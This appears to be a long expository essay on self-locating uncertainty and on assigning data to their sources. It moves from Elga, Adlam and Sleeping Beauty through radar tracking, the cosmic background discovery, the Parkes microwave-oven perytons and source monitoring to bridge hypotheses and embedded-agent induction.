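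Elga also has an argument that doesn't start from symmetry. Al and his exact duplicate are asleep when someone tosses a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Both then wake. In a second case, only one of them wakes, and he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga thinks this man should give heads a probability of 10%, because he has learned nothing that favours either result. If so, a man in the first case should give heads the same probability, supposing that one of those two combinations is true.

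Let p be his probability that he is Al, and suppose the toss is independent of whether he is Al. "Heads and Al" then has probability 0.1p, and "tails and duplicate" has probability 0.9(1 − p). Given that one of these is true, the probability of heads is 10% only if the first is one ninth as probable as the second. That requires p = 1 − p, so p is one half.

Adlam accepts the 10% in the second case but not the step back to the first. In the second case, the two remaining possibilities belong to different worlds, one where the coin landed heads and one where it landed tails, so the uncertainty is superficial. She denies that what someone should believe after learning something always determines what their conditional probabilities should have been beforehand. Her position is consistent, but she defends it by claiming that no probabilities are required in the first case, which is the point in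 dispute. A reader who thinks conditional probabilities should always guide later beliefs still has good reason to side with Elga.

Kelvin McQueen suggested another objection to Adlam. If somebody knows that none of the observers with their experiences is a simulation, they can be certain that they aren't one. If they learn that one in a thousand is, it seems they should still be nearly certain. Adlam replies that the original certainty came from a claim about the world, that the person's experiences are incompatible with being a simulation. Even one exception makes that claim false. This explains how the certainty could disappear all at once, but Adlam must still accept that somebody who thinks they are probably the one exception has made no mistake.

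### What finding one's place can teach

The dispute also affects what an agent may learn about the world once it has found its index. When Adlam wakes and sees that it is seven o'clock, she learns how long she slept, which may be evidence about her health. A robot that discovers it is in cell 4 can work out where it started. But a copy who sees that her hair is blue already knew that one copy would see blue hair. Adlam argues that the copy should change only her beliefs about which copy she is. On this view, an agent should first assign probabilities to possible worlds, then divide each world's probability among the observers in it.

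In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. The problem is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. Elga's rule gives the two tails awakenings equal probabilities. He also argues that if she learned it was Monday, heads and tails would be equally probable, so all three awakenings have the same probability and heads gets 1/3. Adlam thinks her own view supports 1/2, because Beauty learns nothing about the coin from waking.

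*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* also arrives at 1/3, but points out that Elga's rule gives equal shares only to the two awakenings in the tails world, not to all awakenings that feel the same. The coin determines how probable the tails world is compared with the heads world. If the coin had a 10% chance of landing heads, the same reasoning would give heads a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 5%.

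Similar disagreements arise in physics. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement splits the world into branches, each containing a version of the observer who sees one of the results. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) argues that self-locating uncertainty is everywhere in such a universe, and that the weight quantum theory gives each branch can serve as an objective probability. If so, physics would supply the probabilities that Adlam says are missing, and they would usually be unequal. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) concludes that there is no viable way to derive these probabilities. It also doubts other arguments that use self-locating probabilities, including the argument that we may be living in a simulation.

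### Asking what comes next

The physicist Markus Müller (2025) avoids the dispute in *Algorithmic idealism* by asking a different question. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him after his death. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor says this isn't a real question, because the patient already knows everything that will happen: his body will die, and a computer will run a program.

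Müller agrees that no fact about the world answers the patient's question. He also agrees with Adlam that ordinary cases are different, since a patient who asks "Where am I?" can replace "I" with his name and ID number and look for the answer among the facts. But he thinks the doctor's reply is useless to a person who has to decide whether to be scanned. He therefore rejects the assumption that physics should always begin with facts about the world, and starts his theory with what an agent should expect to experience next. He proposes to calculate this using algorithmic information theory, which studies how short a program can produce a given string of data. He claims the theory implies that nobody should ever bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are.

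For the woman who has not yet seen her hair, this replaces "Which copy am I?" with "What colour should I expect to see?" If Müller is right, the second question has an answer even though nothing about the two bodies determines it. But it is unclear how anyone could check that answer. Müller acknowledges that an outsider can't test the patient's question by running the procedure on many people and asking them afterwards, because every simulated person will say that he woke up, whether or not the original patient did.

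## Sensations that fit nowhere in the model

The robot on the ring didn't know which cell it was in, but it knew that one of the ten cells on its map was right. Somebody who smells oranges and sees no fruit may not have the right answer anywhere in her world-model. She has four kinds of candidate to consider:

- An unseen object of a kind she knows, such as peel in a bin or an orange-scented cleaning fluid.
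- A fault in her sense of smell. Some people smell things that aren't there after a head injury or an infection.
- Her own memory or imagination.
- Something her model lacks, such as a plant she has never heard of whose leaves smell of oranges.

She can test some of these explanations. If there is peel in the bin, the smell should get stronger as she approaches the bin and fade when she pinches her nose. If her nose is at fault, she will probably still notice the smell outdoors. If she is imagining it, it may stop when she thinks about something else. The smell of the unknown plant would change in much the same way as the smell of peel, so she might blame the bin until she looked inside and found it empty.

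### Known object, new object or false alarm

A radar operator who sees an unexpected echo faces a similar choice. In *An algorithm for tracking multiple targets*, Reid (1979) described a method that calculates the probabilities that each measurement came from a known object, came from a new object, or is false. Engineers now call this *multiple-hypothesis tracking*.

Chong, Mori and Reid restate the scoring rule in the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion's *Special Issue on Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* (2019). A hypothesis in this method is a complete account of where every echo came from. Its new score is its previous probability multiplied by one factor for each of the following:

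- An echo from a known object contributes p<sub>D</sub> · N. Here p<sub>D</sub> is the probability that the radar detects an object that is present, and N is the height, at the echo, of a bell curve centred on the object's predicted position.
- A known object that produces no echo contributes 1 − p<sub>D</sub>.
- An echo from a new object contributes β<sub>NT</sub>, the density of such echoes.
- A false alarm contributes β<sub>FA</sub>, the density of false alarms.

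The program then divides each score by the total to get a probability.

Suppose a radar covers a channel 100 kilometres long. It is tracking one ship, whose predicted position is kilometre 20 with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre, and it detects a ship 90% of the time. Each scan produces on average 0.5 false alarms and 0.1 echoes from new ships, equally likely to appear anywhere in the channel, so β<sub>FA</sub> is 0.005 per kilometre and β<sub>NT</sub> is 0.001 per kilometre. The next scan shows a single echo. If it came from the tracked ship, the score is 0.9 times the height of the bell curve at the echo's position. Otherwise the radar must have missed the tracked ship, so the score is 0.1 × 0.005 for a false alarm and 0.1 × 0.001 for a new ship.

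| Position of the echo | Tracked ship | False alarm | New ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometre 22 | 98.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Kilometre 23 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| Kilometre 24 | 17% | 69% | 14% |

Now suppose the radar finds the tracked ship at its predicted position and also picks up an echo at kilometre 60. The extra echo is probably a false alarm (83%), but it could be a new ship (17%). On the next scan, an echo appears one kilometre further on. A ship would still be near its old position, while another false alarm could be anywhere. If the radar predicts a new ship's next position with a standard deviation of 2 kilometres, the probability that the first echo came from a ship rises to 84%. A program that had discarded the first echo would give the second only a 17% chance of being a ship. Chong, Mori and Reid explain that the method appealed to naval surveillance in the 1970s because contacts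 were sparse and analysts wanted to put off deciding until they had better data.

A program that can't keep many hypotheses can use the same scores to choose one. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) puts the logarithms of these scores in a matrix that pairs measurements with existing, new and false tracks, so that a standard algorithm can find the best assignment.

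Researchers disagree about what β<sub>NT</sub> means. According to Brekke and Chitre (2018), in *Relationship between Finite Set Statistics and the Multiple Hypothesis Tracker*, some treat it as the rate at which new objects appear, which an engineer can fix in advance. Reid's wording suggests that he meant the density of objects the radar has not yet found, which depends on where the radar has already looked. If the radar detects 90% of ships, each scan that finds nothing in a stretch of water cuts the density of undiscovered ships there to about a tenth, apart from new arrivals. Similarly, if the woman who smells oranges searches the kitchen carefully without finding an orange, she should think it less likely that there is one there.

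Reid's rule can treat unseen fruit as a new object and a faulty nose as a false alarm, but it doesn't cover the unknown plant. A "new ship" in the rule is still a ship, and the program already has a model of how ships move and how often it detects them.

### The 3.5 degrees left over

In 1964, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Telephone Laboratories began measuring the radio noise that reached a 20-foot horn antenna in Holmdel, New Jersey. Radio engineers express the strength of such noise as a temperature in kelvins (K), which are degrees above absolute zero. In *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s* (1965), they reported a total of 6.7 K with the antenna pointing straight up, and divided it like this:

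| Source | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Atmosphere | 2.3 ± 0.3 K |
| Electrical losses in the antenna | 0.8 ± 0.4 K |
| Radiation from the ground | less than 0.1 K |
| Unexplained | 3.5 ± 1.0 K |

The known sources explained 3.2 K, including an allowance of 0.1 K for the ground. The total was uncertain by 0.3 K. Even if every estimate was wrong by its full margin and all the errors made the unexplained part look larger, about 2.5 K of it would remain.

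Penzias and Wilson measured how much of the antenna's noise came from the atmosphere by tilting the antenna. At 60 degrees from the vertical, it points through twice as much air as it does straight up, so the air should contribute 4.6 K instead of 2.3 K. A signal that comes equally from all directions would stay the same as the antenna tilted.

To check how much noise the antenna was picking up from the ground, Penzias and Wilson put a small transmitter at ten places around it and turned the antenna through a full circle each time. Physics Today's *and to Penzias and Wilson for 3 K cosmic background* (1978) gives a less strict limit of about 0.3 K for the ground's contribution, which would still leave more than 3 K unexplained. They also covered most of the antenna's seams with aluminium tape, in case the joints were producing noise, and saw no change. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher,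 they pointed the antenna at New York City, evicted two pigeons and cleaned out the droppings, but the noise remained.

The excess signal that Penzias and Wilson measured was the same in every direction, had no polarisation and did not vary with the seasons. Radio astronomers usually compare a source with a nearby patch of blank sky, but this signal would have cancelled out because it was equally strong in both. Penzias and Wilson could detect it because they compared the antenna with a reference source of known temperature, cooled by liquid helium.

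Dicke, Peebles and colleagues at Princeton (1965) suggested a possible source in a companion letter. They proposed that the universe had once been extremely hot and dense, and that radiation from that time still fills it. As NASA's *Cosmic Times* explains, the radiation would have cooled as the universe expanded, but could still be detectable. An antenna inside this radiation would receive it from all sides in every season. The 3.5 K therefore belonged to the whole of space rather than to any object Penzias and Wilson could have pointed at.

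Penzias and Wilson called this only "a possible explanation", and they had measured just one frequency. In a note added in proof, they compared their result with an earlier measurement of at least 16 K at 404 megahertz, about a tenth of their frequency. The background weakened with frequency much more slowly than radiation from radio sources "of types known to exist" would, which counted against even undiscovered sources of those types. In 1990, the COBE satellite measured the spectrum at many frequencies and found the shape expected of radiation left over from a hot early universe, at about 2.7 K.

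Astronomers had already seen an effect of this radiation without realising it. *Discovery of the CMB* recounts that Andrew McKellar had derived a temperature of 2.3 K from molecules between the stars. One astronomer thought this agreed well with theory, but the theory was about the total energy of starlight. It predicted only about a hundred-millionth of a degree at the wavelength that affected these molecules. A standard textbook of 1950 said the 2.3 K had "a very restricted meaning". Its readers had an accurate number, but they had attributed it to the molecules and so had nothing left to explain.

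### The perytons at Parkes

A strange signal can also come from something familiar. From 1998, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia occasionally recorded brief radio signals that astronomers named *perytons*. Each swept through a range of frequencies, much as a burst from deep space does. Thin ionised gas delays low frequencies more than high ones, so astronomers use the size of the sweep, the *dispersion measure*, to estimate how much gas a signal has crossed. The first known fast radio burst, FRB 010724, had a dispersion measure of 375, and many perytons had values near 400, so if perytons came from Earth, the burst might have too.

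Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, found the source. Other astronomers already suspected it was local, because perytons appeared across the telescope's whole field of view and almost always during office hours. In December 2014, the observatory had installed a monitor that recorded interference over a much wider range of frequencies. Three perytons arrived in one week of January 2015, and the monitor recorded a signal at 2.3–2.5 gigahertz at the time of each. An identical monitor 400 kilometres away recorded a signal in that range for only one of the three, probably by coincidence.

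Microwave ovens operate in that range, but so do wireless networks and other equipment. The monitor also recorded hundreds of these signals without a peryton, so a running oven couldn't be the whole explanation. Petroff and colleagues began testing the ovens on site with mugs of water. On 27 February, one peryton appeared while they were running the oven in the telescope's tower, which was puzzling because the tower was shielded. They later learned that someone had been using the staff kitchen's oven at the same time. On 12 March, they repeated the tests with the telescope pointing where perytons were most common, and detected none.

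On 17 March, they opened the oven doors before the timers had finished. The kitchen oven produced three perytons, each exactly when they opened its door, with dispersion measures of 410, 410 and 400. The oven in the visitors' centre produced six, with values between 190 and 259. Opening a door early produced a peryton about half the time.

This explanation settled the matter because it accounted for many facts that the researchers had not used to choose the ovens. Perytons' dispersion measures were usually around 400 or around 200, and each range matched a different oven. Nearly all the perytons above 300 had occurred when the telescope was at an angle that gave the kitchen oven a clear line of sight to the receiver. All five perytons from weekends, when the kitchen was generally empty, had low dispersion measures.

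The same reasoning ruled out microwave ovens as the source of FRB 010724. The burst arrived at 5:50 in the morning, when the visitors' centre was closed, and the telescope's dish was blocking the line of sight from the kitchen. Its dispersion measure also didn't match signals from the visitors' centre oven.

Petroff and colleagues still couldn't explain how an oven produces the sweep, or reproduce a cluster of 16 perytons that arrived within seven minutes in 1998. Eight of the fifteen gaps between them were within 0.3 seconds of 22 seconds, the period at which the kitchen oven switches its power on and off at lower settings. That is too regular for someone opening the door by hand, so the researchers suggested that cooking foil caught in the door might have let the signal out. They can still securely index most perytons to an oven, even though they can't fully explain how it generates the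 data.

### Heard or imagined?

Unlike an antenna, the woman who smells oranges could be imagining her sensation. In 1981, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term *reality monitoring* for how people decide whether a memory came from perception or from their own thoughts. They proposed that memories of real events tend to contain more detail about sensations, time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more about the thinking that produced them. People use these differences as clues, so they can mistake a vivid daydream for something that happened.

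In 1993, Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended this idea into the *source-monitoring framework*, which also covers choices between two outside sources, such as which of two friends told a story. On their account, people infer a memory's source from the memory's qualities and from what they know, because memories don't usually come with a label that names their source. The survivor did the same when rain had washed away all of her notebook entry except "30".

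*Is it inside my head?* describes a common test. Participants see 24 words on a screen, one at a time. They hear some through headphones and imagine hearing the others. They then see all 24 again, mixed with 12 new words, and say whether they heard each word, imagined it, or had not seen it before.

*Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* reports results for 1,375 people at several sites who took a memory test on whether they had heard or imagined words. On average, they answered correctly 65% of the time, mistook heard words for imagined ones 6.3 times, and mistook imagined words for heard ones 4.0 times. People who reported more hallucination-like experiences were no more likely to think they had heard an imagined word (correlation 0.02), and the study was large enough to rule out even a modest correlation.

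*Monitoring what is real* found the opposite pattern of errors in a test with pairs of words, where participants more often took imagined words for perceived ones. The study used different materials, but it also counted errors differently. For each kind of word, it used the proportion of errors that named the wrong source, a measure explained in *Testing continuum models of psychosis*. Suppose a woman calls six heard words imagined and twelve new, and calls four imagined words heard and four new. She mistakes heard words for imagined ones more often by number (six against four), but imagined words for heard ones more often by proportion (a half against a third). A claim that people tend to err in one direction therefore needs to specify the measure.

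### Whether a sight and a sound share a cause

People also have to decide whether two sensations have the same source. If somebody sees a bush move and hears a bird call, the bird may have moved the bush, or the wind may have moved it while a bird called elsewhere. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007), Körding, Beierholm and colleagues modelled this choice with a variable C, which is 1 for a common cause and 2 for separate causes. C is a kind of association variable, since it indicates whether both sensations belong to one component of the model.

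Let x<sub>V</sub> be the direction in which the observer registers the sight, x<sub>A</sub> the direction in which she registers the sound, and p the prior probability of a common cause. By Bayes' rule,

P(C=1 | x<sub>V</sub>, x<sub>A</sub>) = p · P(x<sub>V</sub>, x<sub>A</sub> | C=1) / [p · P(x<sub>V</sub>, x<sub>A</sub> | C=1) + (1 − p) · P(x<sub>V</sub>, x<sub>A</sub> | C=2)]

With a common cause at position s, both measurements are noisy readings of s. The model doesn't know s, so it averages over every possible position:

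P(x<sub>V</sub>, x<sub>A</sub> | C=1) = ∫ P(x<sub>V</sub> | s) P(x<sub>A</sub> | s) P(s) ds

If the causes are separate, it averages over the two positions independently and multiplies the results. All the distributions are bell curves, and P(s) is highest straight ahead.

Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 students. Each trial presented a flash, a burst of noise, or both, at any of five positions from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right. The students pressed buttons to report where the flash and the sound were. With four adjustable parameters, the model explained 97% of the variance in 250 averaged data points. In the best fit, the typical error was 2.1 degrees for vision and 9.2 degrees for hearing, the prior over positions had a standard deviation of 12.3 degrees, and the prior probability of a common cause was 28%.

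With these values, suppose an observer sees a flash straight ahead. If the sound also seems to come from straight ahead, the probability of a common cause rises from 28% to 39%. If the sound seems to come from 10 degrees to the right, the probability is 31%, and at 20 degrees it is 14%. The probability falls slowly with the angle because hearing locates sounds imprecisely.

The model then averages the position estimates for one cause and for two, weighting each by its probability. With the sound at 10 degrees, the best estimate of its position would be 0.5 degrees if it shared a cause with the flash, because vision is so much more accurate. If it had its own cause, the estimate would be 6.4 degrees, pulled in from 10 by the expectation that things are straight ahead. The weighted average is 4.6 degrees.

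Models that always combine the two senses, or always separate them, fitted the students' answers much worse. The common-cause model also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment. When people judged that a flash and a sound had separate causes, they tended to point to the far side of the sound, away from the flash. People are more likely to judge the causes separate when noise in their hearing makes the sound seem further from the flash than it was, so the trials with that judgment contain more errors in that direction.

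Later work supports the central idea but not all the details. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a 2026 review, reports that humans and other primates combine sight and sound less and less as the gap between them grows, with no sudden switch. *Task-uninformative visual stimuli improve auditory spatial discrimination in humans* reports that certain shapes on a screen helped people judge where a tone came from. The theory doesn't predict this, because an ideal observer of this kind would have gained nothing from the shapes.

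Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, tested the assumptions about noise and expectations on 15 people, who each did 3,000 trials. They kept the choice between common and separate causes. They found that the senses become less accurate away from the centre, until the error levels off, and that people's expectations have a sharper central peak and broader tails than a bell curve. This matters for indexing because an agent that underestimates its noise at the edge of its vision will too readily conclude that a sight and a sound are unrelated.

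### Giving a probability to "none of the above"

The two hypotheses in Körding's experiment, a common cause and separate causes, cover every possibility. But the woman who smells oranges also needs a hypothesis for sources she can't describe. She could assign "none of the above" a prior probability of 1%, but Bayes' rule also requires P(datum | none of the above), the probability of this smell if the source is unknown.

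Even if she leaves the probability of an unknown source at 1%, she is still choosing this likelihood, because the probability stays there only if an unknown source predicts the datum exactly as well as the known sources do on average. That assumption is absurd if the known sources fit very badly. Omitting "none of the above" is worse, because all the probability is then divided among the known sources, however badly they fit.

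Suppose the client in the greenhouse gives the outdoor temperature, the heater setting and the indoor temperature a prior probability of 33% each, and an unknown source 1%. The three known sources have the same bell curves as before. She assumes an unknown source is equally likely to produce any number in some range, and tries two ranges. The table shows the probability that the source is unknown after each of three possible reports.

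| Report | Unknown source ranges from 0 to 20 | Unknown source ranges from 0 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| X=2 | 0.3% | 0.006% |
| X=14 | 51% | 2% |
| X=40 | 0% | almost 100% |

Without the extra entry, she would be almost certain that X=40 was the indoor temperature, even though it is more than eleven standard deviations above what she expected. With the wide range, she correctly suspects another source, but the narrow range accidentally rules out an unknown source for 40. At X=14, changing only the range takes her from being nearly certain that she knows the source to a 50% chance that she doesn't.

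Philosophers of science call "none of the above" the *catch-all hypothesis*. Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that nobody can calculate its likelihood, because that would require predicting which theories scientists will invent. He suggested comparing only the theories people already have. This lets the client calculate, after hearing "X=2", that the heater is about seven times as probable as the outdoor temperature, without considering unknown sources. But she can't use that ratio to decide whether to look for a source outside her model, since both explanations could be bad even if one is far better than the other.

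A practical alternative is to look for a new source whenever all the known sources fit badly. This avoids stating a likelihood for the unknown source but still implies one. In the column with the wide range, the unknown source has a score of 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, for any number up to 1,000, so it becomes the more probable answer whenever the known sources' total score falls below that. Setting a cutoff at 0.00001 therefore gives the same decision. Someone may be able to improve the cutoff by checking how often similar surprises turned out to have a new source, much as a radar engineer estimates false alarm rates. But past surprises may be a poor guide to a source of an entirely new kind.

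An even spread also doesn't change with experience. If the client hears 40 every day for a week, the spread gives the seventh 40 the same low probability as the first. She would do better to add a latent variable for "whatever produces these 40s" and expect its next value to be near 40. A tracking program treats a possible new ship this way after one echo, except that the client doesn't yet know what kind of thing she is tracking. The grower did the same when she spoke of "the leak" before finding one. The variable can start with almost no properties and gain them as data arrive, and those properties provide the likelihood that "none of the above" lacked.

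Astronomers at Parkes used the word "peryton" as a placeholder for radio signals they couldn't explain, years before anyone suspected microwave ovens. They knew that perytons filled the telescope's field of view, arrived in office hours and often had a dispersion measure near 400, so they could check any proposed source against that description. The placeholder misleadingly suggested a single source, when the perytons came from at least two ovens.

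## Does the problem reduce to updating on one's own sensory input?

The woman who smells oranges may not know where the smell comes from, but she can hardly doubt that she smells something. Perhaps that is all the indexing she needs. The smell belongs to the variable "what I smell now", and what produced it is an ordinary question about causes. The full argument has four steps:

1. Every datum reaches the agent through its own sensors.
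2. The agent's design fixes which variable in its model each sensor feeds.
3. Everything else the agent concludes from the datum is inference about latent variables.
4. So there is no separate indexing problem.

On this view, the greenhouse client never receives a bare "X=2". She hears a voice, and the sound belongs to the variable for what her ears register. She treats what the investigator measured as a latent variable and infers it by Bayes' rule. The argument has considerable support, because the calculation with the association variable k already treats the index as one more unknown. If the argument succeeds, the problem Wentworth describes is a familiar inference task under a new name.

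Step 1 holds if "sensor" is defined broadly enough to include memory and calculation, since people also learn things by remembering and by doing sums in their heads. Steps 2 and 3 need more attention.

### The variable that receives the input

The best support for step 2 comes from Wentworth himself. In 2024, he and Lorell wrote that, as they picture a Bayesian agent, the latent variables in its model don't have to correspond to anything in the world, but its observation variables have "some rigid 'correspondence'" to its inputs, because the agent maps each input it receives to an observation variable.

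In Wentworth's 2020 post, a datum arrives as a statement about some variable in the middle of the model, and the agent has to work out which variable it is. In the 2024 account, data arrive at the edge of the model, and the agent updates variables one by one, moving inwards. The two are compatible because the 2020 account starts later in the process, after the client has turned the sound of a voice into a report about X.

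Wentworth and Lorell also give an example that shows how little the rigid correspondence guarantees. They imagine an agent that believes it lives in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, but whose input comes from a light sensor in an office. If each reading goes to the variable for one particular cell, the correspondence never fails, yet the agent is wrong about the source of every reading because there is no grid. Wentworth and Lorell expect such an agent to be very confused but still count it as a valid Bayesian agent.

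Step 2 may therefore mean only that each input always enters the model at the same variable, which a designer can arrange. Or it may mean that the agent knows which physical thing produces that input, which is a belief about the world and can be false. A computer can always reach itself at the network address 127.0.0.1, but a technician can't use that address to find out which building the computer is in.

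### Sensors are objects in the world

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment it might face. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, AIXI conceives of the environment as if it had a slot for the agent to fit into. Such an agent never has to look for its own sensors. But an embedded agent's thermometer is one more object in the greenhouse, along with the cable, the socket and the computer's memory. So the agent needs a *bridge hypothesis*, a hypothesis about which physical events in the modelled world correspond to its own inputs.

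In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Rob Bensinger describes an algorithm that receives a sequence of colours (cyan, magenta and yellow) and has to predict the next one. Suppose its theory of the world describes tiles and their possible states. The algorithm can't test this theory against its inputs until it has a rule connecting the two, such as "when this tile is in that state, I receive cyan". Bensinger calls this a bridge rule, and it becomes a bridge hypothesis when the agent gives it a probability and can revise it.

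Nate Soares's 2015 MIRI technical report, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the wider task, in which an agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains the agent and carries out its computations. In Ray Solomonoff's older theory of induction, a hypothesis only has to produce the right sequence of data. A hypothesis about a whole universe produces much more than that sequence, so the agent also has to know where in that universe its data appear.

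A robot with a temperature probe on each arm illustrates how an agent can test a bridge hypothesis. The left probe was originally plugged into channel 1 and the right probe into channel 2. After a repair, the robot assigns a 1% probability that the technician swapped the plugs. It holds its left arm next to a heater, and channel 2 reads hot while channel 1 reads cold. Suppose a probe beside the heater reads hot 95% of the time, a probe away from it reads hot 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the plugs are swapped, this pair of readings has probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If they aren't, it has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The probability of a swap therefore rises from 1% to 78%, and to 99.9% if the robot repeats the test with the same result.

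A moved probe can be harder to detect than a rewired one. Suppose the greenhouse air normally changes by 12 degrees between day and night and the soil by 2. If the "air" probe falls into a flower bed, its readings will still be plausible temperatures, but they will change much less over a day. The agent could attribute this to cloudy weather for some time before suspecting the probe.

Both examples are compatible with the reduction argument. The position of the plugs is a latent variable, and the robot inferred it from its inputs, as step 3 requires. But the robot could infer this only because its model included the possibility that the plugs had been swapped. If its designer had hard-coded channel 1 as the left arm, the robot would have had to explain the readings another way, such as by a second heater on its right and a fault in its left probe. It could never have corrected the mistake,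 like the kidnapped robot that assigns zero probability to its true position.

### Doubts about bridge hypotheses

Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward" in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*. An agent that keeps physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses in separate categories may penalise complexity wrongly in one of them. If it penalises complicated bridges too lightly, for example, it could keep a bad theory of physics and explain every failed prediction by a strange connection to its sensors. Bensinger also worries that an agent using a scheme suited to one kind of brain would fail to predict what it would experience after expanding its visual cortex onto new hardware. The robot with the swapped plugs kept the same two channels, but an agent that adds a new kind of sensor needs a new variable, whose properties can't be determined from the agent's original design.

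Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that keeps three things separate: its introspective knowledge of itself, its hypotheses about the universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. They are unsure whether this is the right structure, and remark that nobody imagines babies learning this way. They also note that a large enough world may contain copies of the agent, in which case "my input" may not refer to a single place.

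Another reason to doubt that a bridge hypothesis is enough is that an agent can learn one while still treating itself as outside the world. Suppose AIXI holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera and sees everything upside down. It can work out that gravity hasn't changed and that the glass has altered its view. It has then learned a rule connecting the world to its inputs, but it still has no reason to expect that a hammer could end its thinking. An embedded agent has to find its own computations in its model, as well as the things that affect its view.

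### What it costs to say where the observer is

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, proposes counting the observer's location as part of a theory. He represents a theory of the universe as a program, q, that outputs the universe's whole history as a string of bits. A second program, s, reads this string and extracts what one observer sees. Because s has to encode the observer's location, orientation and powers of perception, it serves as a bridge hypothesis.

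Hutter considers only pairs of programs that reproduce the observer's past experience exactly. Among these, he selects the pair with the smallest total length:

Length(q) + Length(s)

This is a version of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that are otherwise equally good. A theory usually doesn't pay much for a large universe. If there are N possibilities, picking out one of them takes about log<sub>2</sub> N bits, and Hutter estimates the following costs:

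| What the address picks out | Number of possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun, among all the stars that have ever existed | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 75 |
| The Earth, among the Sun's planets | 8 | 3 |
| One person, among living humans | 7 billion | 33 |

The total is 111 bits. Hutter guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. The person's address would add less than 1% to that. He therefore thinks astronomers were right to accept theories that removed humans from the centre of the universe.

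The 111 bits don't cover everything in s, though. They index a numbered list of stars, planets and people, but a program that reads the raw state of the universe would first have to recognise a star or a person. Hutter mentions that coordinates in space and time would also work and would still need few bits. But s would still have to turn the state of the matter at those coordinates into the signals in someone's optic nerve, and a bridge hypothesis is meant to describe that step.

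The rule matters most for theories that contain everything. For example, a theory might say that every string of three bits exists, listed in order from 000 to 111. The program for this list is very short, and the list must contain whatever the observer has seen. If she has seen 101, her string is entry number 5, counting from zero. In binary, 5 is 101, so to give her position in the list she has to write out everything she has seen.

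The same happens with strings of any length n. There are 2<sup>n</sup> of them, so an address takes n bits, as many as the observations themselves. Rearranging the list would shorten some addresses, but there are so few short addresses that fewer than one string in 500 can have one that saves ten bits or more. The theory can't predict anything either. The list of four-bit strings contains both 1010 and 1011, so it gives no reason to expect a 0 rather than a 1 after 101.

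Without the second term, Length(s), this theory would rank above any physical theory. The reduction argument therefore depends on what the agent updates on. If the agent learns only that its observations occur somewhere, it can't count them against a theory in which every possible observation occurs somewhere. To do that, it has to learn that they occur at its own position, and a theory that doesn't specify the position makes no prediction about them.

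Hutter's rule fits step 3 well, since he treats the observer's location as something to infer along with the laws of physics. But he takes the weaker meaning of step 2 for granted by assuming that the observer's experience is a single sequence of bits that grows with time, like the file in which a robot stores the signal from its camera. For an embedded agent, that file is also a physical object, and the design guarantees only where each input goes when it arrives. If a faulty disk later replaces part of Tuesday's recording with Monday's, the variable for Tuesday noon will hold a picture from Monday.

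### Finding the agent inside its model

A bridge hypothesis assumes that the agent appears somewhere in the model. One way to check this is to describe both the agent and its world-model as Turing machines, which are abstract computers that work on a tape divided into cells. At each step, a machine reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell along the tape or stays put, and enters a new state.

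The model contains a *simulation embedding* of the agent if we can pair the agent's states with states of the model so that each starting state of the agent has a partner. Whenever the agent can go from state p to state p′ by a particular combination of reading, writing and moving, p's partner must also be able to go to a partner of p′ by the same combination. So at some point in its run, the model can copy the agent's behaviour exactly.

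For example, suppose the agent reads a bit, copies it into the next cell, goes back and stops. A model with a simulation embedding has to perform these steps consecutively, with nothing in between. This is unrealistic, because the rest of the world doesn't pause while an agent thinks. The requirement also means that nothing can interrupt the agent halfway through a thought. The model can still leave the agent out afterwards, as it should if a dropped anvil has destroyed the agent.

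A *weak simulation embedding* describes an embedded agent much better, because it allows the model to do other things between the agent's steps. After copying the bit, the model might update the weather before it reaches the agent's next step. It may also never reach that step, because the definition only requires that a path to it exists.

An embedding would also help with the bridge, because the cell that the simulated agent reads is the place in the model where its input comes from. But the criterion has several limits:

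- It compares the agent's individual steps. If the model contains a different program that always gives the same answers, the agent won't find itself there. Allowing for equivalent programs would fix this, but no program can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function.
- It requires a full description of the agent's program, which a human doesn't have.
- It requires only that a path exists in the diagram of the model's states. The model might never take that path when it runs.
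- A model may contain two embeddings, which would leave the agent uncertain which copy it is.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed another approach, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, in 2021. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, discusses how it helps with naturalized induction, the problem of learning world-models that include oneself. In infra-Bayesian reasoning, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. The agent can therefore use hypotheses that describe only some features of a world too large to model completely.

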